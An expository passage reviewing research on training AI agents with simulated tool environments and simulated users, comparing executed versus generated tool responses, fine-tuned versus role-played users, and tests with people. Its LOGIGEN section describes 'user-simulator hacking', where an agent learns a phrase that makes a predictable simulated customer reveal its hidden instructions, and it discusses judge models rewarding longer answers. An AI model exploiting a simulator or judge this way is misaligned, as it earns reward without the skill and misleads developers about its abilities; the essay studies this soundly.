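Invented worlds can also differ in how consistently they follow their own rules. For *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,000 small applications, such as an online shop or a hospital scheduler, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. Each application has a database of invented records and an average of 35 tools, which are written in about 2,000 lines of Python. When an agent calls a tool, the code runs and changes the database.

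A second version of the training used the same tasks and tools, but GPT-5 wrote the tools' responses instead of a program computing them. The same model invented the contents of both versions, and neither contained records from a real shop or hospital.

Wang and colleagues trained agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 3,315 tasks from 526 of the applications. They tested them on BFCL, τ²-Bench and MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers for work such as navigation and financial analysis. Agents trained with executed code outperformed agents trained with simulated responses in all nine comparisons, by half a point to 13 points.

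According to the plain-language summary of *Agent World Model*, the programs behave consistently and also allow automatic grading of the agent by inspecting the database. A simulated session leaves no database to inspect, so its reward presumably depended on how a language model judged the conversation. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the executed applications with different kinds of reward, which helps to separate the effect of consistency from that of grading. The table averages their results over the three sizes of agent.

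| Responses from | Reward based on | BFCL | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | Presumably the conversation | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Executed code | The conversation | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Executed code | A program's check of the database and final answer | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Executed code | Both | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

When a language model judged only the conversation, agents trained with executed code lost most of their lead over those trained with simulated responses. They scored slightly lower on two tests and higher on the third. Consistent responses alone therefore can't explain most of the improvement. The agents improved most when the judge could also read a record of what had changed in the database.

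Two of Wang and colleagues' examples show why it is useful to check both the conversation and the database. In one, a tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the wrong copy. Every later call succeeded, so the conversation looked fine, but the database showed that the user's intended event hadn't changed. In the other, the agent had completed its task but the database looked the same before and after. A strict program would have marked this as a failure, while a judge that could also read the conversation recognised the success.

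The applications still had bugs even though their code was executed. GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74 of 100 sampled applications and judged that bugs blocked 14% of the tasks. About 4% of training sessions hit an environment error. But a bug usually behaves the same way on every attempt, and a failed call can be traced to the code. The judge could also attribute a failure to the environment instead of the agent.

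The number of applications also mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained the 4B agent on ten applications, its performance dropped sharply, probably because it learned the peculiarities of those ten. Training on 100 brought substantial gains, and 526 brought more. Learning an invented detail, such as the name of a field or the order of two calls, helps the agent earn rewards only in the application that has it. Reading a tool's description before calling it works in nearly all applications, so training on many of them favours that habit over learning the details of any one.

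## Training with simulated users and testing with people

A developer who has a tool's code can run the tool instead of simulating it, but no program behaves exactly as a customer would. An agent that needs thousands of practice conversations will have most of them with a language model. Only tests with people can show whether this practice makes the agent better at dealing with people, and few experiments have included such tests.

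### Four simulated users for one assistant

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat assistant with 3 billion weights and no tools. The copies differed only in the simulated user they trained with.

Each practice conversation had a goal that a language model had summarised from a real conversation, such as rewriting a text more concisely. The simulated user received the goal, but the assistant had to infer it. After at most five messages from each side, two judge models scored the assistant from 0 to 10 based on the conversation and the goal. The average score was the reward, and Suh and colleagues trained each copy with GRPO until the reward levelled off.

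The four simulated users were all versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- a basic role-player, with instructions to act as a human user and not to be too detailed
- a role-player that took over after a real person's opening message
- a role-player with a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience
- a fine-tuned user, which had learned to predict people's messages in 268,636 English conversations

These conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of what people wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024.

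Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement on a topic they picked from a list. At every turn, two anonymous assistants answered side by side. The participant chose the better answer, gave a reason for the choice, and continued the conversation from that answer, for at least five turns. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices per pair.

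People preferred the assistant trained with the basic role-player over the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons (95% interval 46.5 to 54.9). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user over the untrained one in 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8). When the two trained assistants were compared directly, people preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user in 57.3% of comparisons (53.4 to 61.1).

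Practising with the role-player may still have helped, since the interval allows a gain of almost five points. The better assistant's lead is modest, because people still chose the untrained one about two times in five. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, so the intervals cover the variation between conversations but not between repeated training runs.

### Where the difference came from

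The human test left out two of the simulated users, but all four assistants were also tested on WildBench, which is based on 1,024 WildChat conversations that were not in the training data. The assistant receives a real conversation and writes the next response. Three judge models, different from those used in training, then check the response against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation.

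| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-player, varied manner | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

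Real opening messages account for some of the fine-tuned user's advantage. Giving the role-player real openings raised its assistant's win rate by 4.5 points, about a third of the way to the 68.4% of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. The fine-tuned user also started from real openings during training, while the basic role-player wrote its own. The human test compared only the assistants trained with these two, so it can't separate the effect of the openings from that of the later messages. Varying the role-player's manner added little, as the assistant trained that way won only 51.0% of comparisons with the one whose role-player just had real openings.

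The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 12.9 points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with the basic role-player, and 10.2 points more in editing, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Training with the fine-tuned user hardly changed the assistant's numerical accuracy or the correctness of its code. It seems to have learned how to deal with users without becoming better at solving problems. The human test covered only writing, where WildBench showed some of the largest differences, so people might notice less improvement in other work.

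Participants often described this assistant's writing as personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long or too literary. They praised the role-player's assistant for complete, clearly structured drafts, but often found the drafts stiff, with too many bullet points.

### Larger simulators

To test whether a more capable model plays a more convincing user, Suh and colleagues repeated the training with simulators of different sizes, always with the same 3B assistant. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on WildBench.

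| Model behind the simulated user | Role-player, varied manner | Fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | – | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | – | 75.0% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 60.0% | – |
| Qwen3, 32B | 63.3% | – |

They conclude that scaling up helps fine-tuned users but brings role-players no statistically significant gain. Their direct comparisons show a slightly smaller contrast. With fine-tuned users, the assistant trained with the 32B user beat the one trained with the 14B user in 56.8% of comparisons, a clear gain, but the one trained with the 14B user beat the one trained with the 7B user in only 51.9%, which could be chance. With role-players, the assistant trained with Qwen3-32B beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B in 53.3% of comparisons. With a margin of error of 2.7 points, that is barely statistically significant. Its lead over the assistant trained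 with the older Qwen2.5-14B could be chance.

Even so, training with the smallest fine-tuned user simulator produced an assistant at least as good as training with the largest prompted one did. A developer with some real conversations would probably do better to fine-tune a small model on them than to prompt a model four times its size.

### Changing partners

Suh and colleagues also paired each trained assistant with simulated users it hadn't met. The marks below are out of 100.

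| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the basic role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player scored 88.5 with the role-player but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. Some of this drop is because the fine-tuned user is harder to work with, since the untrained assistant also scored 7.6 points lower with it. But the trained assistant's lead over the untrained one also shrank, from 20 points to 12. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did as well with the role-player as the assistant trained with the role-player did.

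The second fine-tuned user was trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, and wasn't used to train the assistant. Results with it were almost the same, so the assistant's advantage wasn't limited to one simulator's habits. In a related comparison, an assistant trained with real openings and role-played replies fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned user went on, while the gap stayed about the same with a role-playing user.

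This test ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, at far lower cost, but it exaggerated the gains. The assistant trained with the role-player led the untrained one by 12 points even with the fine-tuned users, while people hardly preferred it.

A likely reason is that the marks came from the same kind of judge models as the training reward. An assistant that has learned to give answers these models mark highly, such as longer ones, will get better marks from them whoever the user is. Models supplied the reward in every condition, so the real conversations made only the simulated user's behaviour more realistic. The fine-tuned user's success shows that this can be enough for people to notice an improvement, but it doesn't make the judges' marks a good measure of what people want.

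### What the real conversations contributed

Fine-tuning the simulator may have helped for either of two reasons. The 14B model may have first learned how people talk to chatbots from WildChat. Or it may already have been able to imitate them, but its training as an assistant suppressed this ability and fine-tuning restored it. The second explanation also seems to fit the Qwen team's result, in which terminal recordings improved simulated search results.

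The scaling results fit both explanations. A larger role-player has presumably learned more about people, but it has also had more assistant training, which could keep that knowledge from showing. If the knowledge wasn't in the pretraining text, a larger model would lack it too. A larger fine-tuned model can learn more from the same conversations, but it also has more existing knowledge to bring out. Fine-tuning on only a few hundred conversations would be a better test. If that worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on 268,636, the conversations would mostly have been bringing out knowledge the model already had.

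In either case, the training used outside information. A model that can write like a curt, chatty or angry user still needs information about real chatbot users to match how common each type is. The role-player with a varied manner had some of the range but not the proportions. WildChat is public, so the model may have read part of it during pretraining without using it when it played a user. The basic role-player also had some outside information, since its goals came from real conversations.

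This result is mixed evidence on the circularity objection. Training with little information about real users produced no improvement that people could reliably detect, but training with much more information produced a modest one, without anyone having to rate the assistant during training.

### An earlier success with a role-playing user

Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and colleagues had already reported a clear success with a role-playing user in *CollabLLM* (2025). Suh and colleagues took the design of their human test from that paper. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in simulated conversations, then had 201 people write the same three kinds of text with an assistant. The training raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

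Differences between the rewards could explain this. CollabLLM's training simulates how the conversation might continue after a response and rewards the response based on that continuation. In document writing, the reward depends on how closely the final text matches a target article, with a penalty for length and a bonus from a judge model for interactivity. The target articles came from the publishing site Medium, so the reward included outside information even though a language model played the user. The length penalty may also have saved people time directly. Suh and colleagues' reward came entirely from judge models, which tend to favour long answers.

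The two human tests also measured different things. In the CollabLLM study, each person worked with one assistant for at least eight turns and rated it from 1 to 10. Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two answers at every turn. A clarifying question may look worse than a finished draft beside it, even if it would save the user three rounds of corrections later. Because the conversation continued from whichever answer the participant chose, an assistant often had to build on the other assistant's last message. This makes planning several turns ahead, which CollabLLM's reward encourages, less useful.

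The benefit of CollabLLM training may also depend on which model is trained. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, repeated the training on a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, and found almost no gain. On document editing, its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a target text, rose from 32.2 to 33.1. Its accuracy in mathematics conversations stayed at 82.3%. A language model played the user in these tests, so the results don't contradict the ratings from people.

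No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The two studies show that developers can't rely on role-playing users to help, although such users might still help in some cases. The studies also show that the reward may matter as much as the user.

### When the customer is too predictable

An agent can learn bad habits from a simulated user even without a judge model. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on invented businesses, with a real database enforcing the rules. The reward depended on how close each action brought the database to the correct final state, with a penalty for breaking a rule. An agent therefore couldn't earn reward by sounding helpful, but it still relied on the simulated customer to state the request.

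Two agents were trained from the same 32B model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer. The customer's temperature was set to 0.1 for one agent, which made the customer predictable, and to 1.0 for the other. The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster.

The results on τ²-Bench were different when GPT-4.1 played the customer. On retail tasks, the agent trained with the predictable customer improved until about training step 600 or 700, then got sharply worse. The other agent held steady or kept improving, and eventually overtook it. The first agent showed no decline when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the test, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have picked the wrong agent.

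Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". Suppose a customer will accept a travel voucher if the airline refuses a refund, but won't mention this unless the agent gives a good reason to. If a certain phrase always gets a simulated customer to reveal its whole instruction, the agent can put the database in the right state without learning to negotiate. GPT-4.1 may not respond to the phrase that way, and a person probably wouldn't.

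The higher training reward is weak evidence of this on its own, because a predictable customer is also easier to learn from. The later drop with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence, since the agent was still doing well with the customer it had trained on. Ha and Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in a video game, where agents scored best in the simulator at the lowest temperature but transferred better at a higher one. However, the experiment with GPT-4.1 only shows a failure to transfer between two models. With people, an agent's performance could drop earlier, later or not at all.

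The same limit applies to *LOGIGEN*'s main result. The fully trained 32B agent completed 79.5% of τ²-Bench's tasks, up from 40.7% before training, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and this test, with the higher temperature used in training. Because the databases were executed, much of the gain is likely real skill with tools, but it is unknown how much would remain with human customers.

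### Nine unfamiliar users

Raising the temperature makes a simulated customer more varied, but not necessarily more human. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a simulated user with 9 billion weights to be both. They first trained it to predict people's messages in conversations with assistants. They then trained it to write a private thought before each message, using ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people had written down why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply.

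Finally, the simulator was trained with reinforcement learning on a range of simulation tasks, including acting out 13 kinds of awkward behaviour that Phan and colleagues had identified in ThoughtTrace. These include judging the result by criteria the user never mentioned, changing the requirements bit by bit, and not answering a clarifying question properly. The simulator practised them as a customer in support scenarios with written company policies, and lost reward if it described the behaviour instead of acting it out.

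Phan and colleagues then trained one agent on multi-turn tasks with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents with nine other models as users, in eight environments, three of which were not used in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored an average of 29.54 across the nine test users, compared with 26.10 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5. The MIMESIS-trained agent did better with every test user, by between 1.46 points (Claude Opus 5) and 4.55 points (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

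Four of the test users were models that other researchers had built to simulate people, and five were general-purpose models. The average gain was 3.4 points in both groups. The agent therefore also improved with users unlike the one it trained with.

All nine simulated users were still language models. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, an assistant kept a 12-point lead with unfamiliar simulated users but had no clear lead with people, so a gain of 3.4 points with simulated users could easily disappear with people. The *MIMESIS* result also doesn't separate the effect of realism from that of difficulty. A user who withholds requirements gives the agent practice in asking about them, and such practice helped Lyu and colleagues' agents even though the tools were invented. Training an agent with a GPT-5.5 user instructed to be equally uncooperative would help show what the human records added.

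Phan and colleagues found another use for the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a coaching model receives the agent's response, the simulated user's thought about it and the user's next message, and writes a short note on how the response could have been better. A copy of the agent then rescores the original response with the note in its prompt. Each token *y* gets the weight

*g* = σ(β[log *p*(*y* | conversation, note) − log *p*(*y* | conversation)]),

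where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the weight reacts. Training then makes each token more likely in proportion to its weight, so words that still look good in the light of the note gain the most.

This raised the average score with the nine test users from 29.54 to 31.09, with gains for all nine. The agent gets no notes after training, so it has to anticipate what the user wants. But as Phan and colleagues point out, the simulator invents the thoughts. They are useful to the extent that the simulator learned from ThoughtTrace how people react, and a real customer may be annoyed by something else.

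### Calibrating the simulated user

If unrealistic users are the problem, the obvious remedy is to calibrate the simulator on real conversations before training the agent. Wang and colleagues make the theoretical case for this. They consider conversations of *H* rounds where the reward in each round is at most *R*, and define δᵢ as the simulator's average error in predicting the user's reply in round *i*. An agent's total reward in simulation can then differ from its total reward with real users by at most

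*R* × [*H*δ₀ + (*H* − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_{*H*−1}].

In a seven-round conversation, an error in the user's first reply counts seven times as much as the same error in the last reply, because it can disrupt everything that follows.

This is a version of the simulation lemma that uses average errors over the conversations the agent would have with real users, rather than the worst case over all possible conversations. These averages are easier to estimate from records, but the estimates go out of date as training changes the agent, because a changed agent will have different conversations with users.

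Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B simulator and used it to train Gemma-3-4B. For comparison, they trained the same agent on fixed conversations and with the 7B model as a plain role-player.

| Training | Document editing, BLEU | Mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Role-playing user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

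In document editing, the agent trained with the role-player did worse than the untrained agent, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better than both. In mathematics, the difference between training with the two simulated users is small enough to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on conversations with no human users, although they describe the method as aligning the simulator with human behaviour. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in all of these conversations. It also played the user in the tests and judged the mathematics answers. The experiment therefore shows that an agent does better with a particular user after practising with a good imitation of that user. This supports the idea behind calibration, and fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations should have the same effect if people are as easy to imitate as Qwen3-235B.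 Suh and colleagues' test with people is much better evidence on that point.

A simulator can also become less well calibrated as the assistant trains. A simulator fine-tuned on WildChat has learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it has no examples of how people respond to the way of talking that the assistant develops in training.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting each practice conversation partway through a real one and simulating only the next few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant can't learn the value of a clarifying question if the conversation stops before the answer becomes useful. They also suggest a cycle like the one Ha and Schmidhuber recommended, in which people use the improved assistant from time to time and the simulator learns from the new conversations. Involving people again would bring back some of the cost that simulation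 was meant to avoid.

For agents that use tools, the first step is to collect suitable conversations. Suh and colleagues expect their fine-tuned user to do badly as a τ-bench customer, because it learned from short summaries of what people wanted, while τ-bench's simulated customer has to follow instructions thousands of tokens long. People also talk differently when they want a refund than when they want help with a poem. Zhou and colleagues made a start by recording conversations between people and a τ-bench agent, but they collected only 495.
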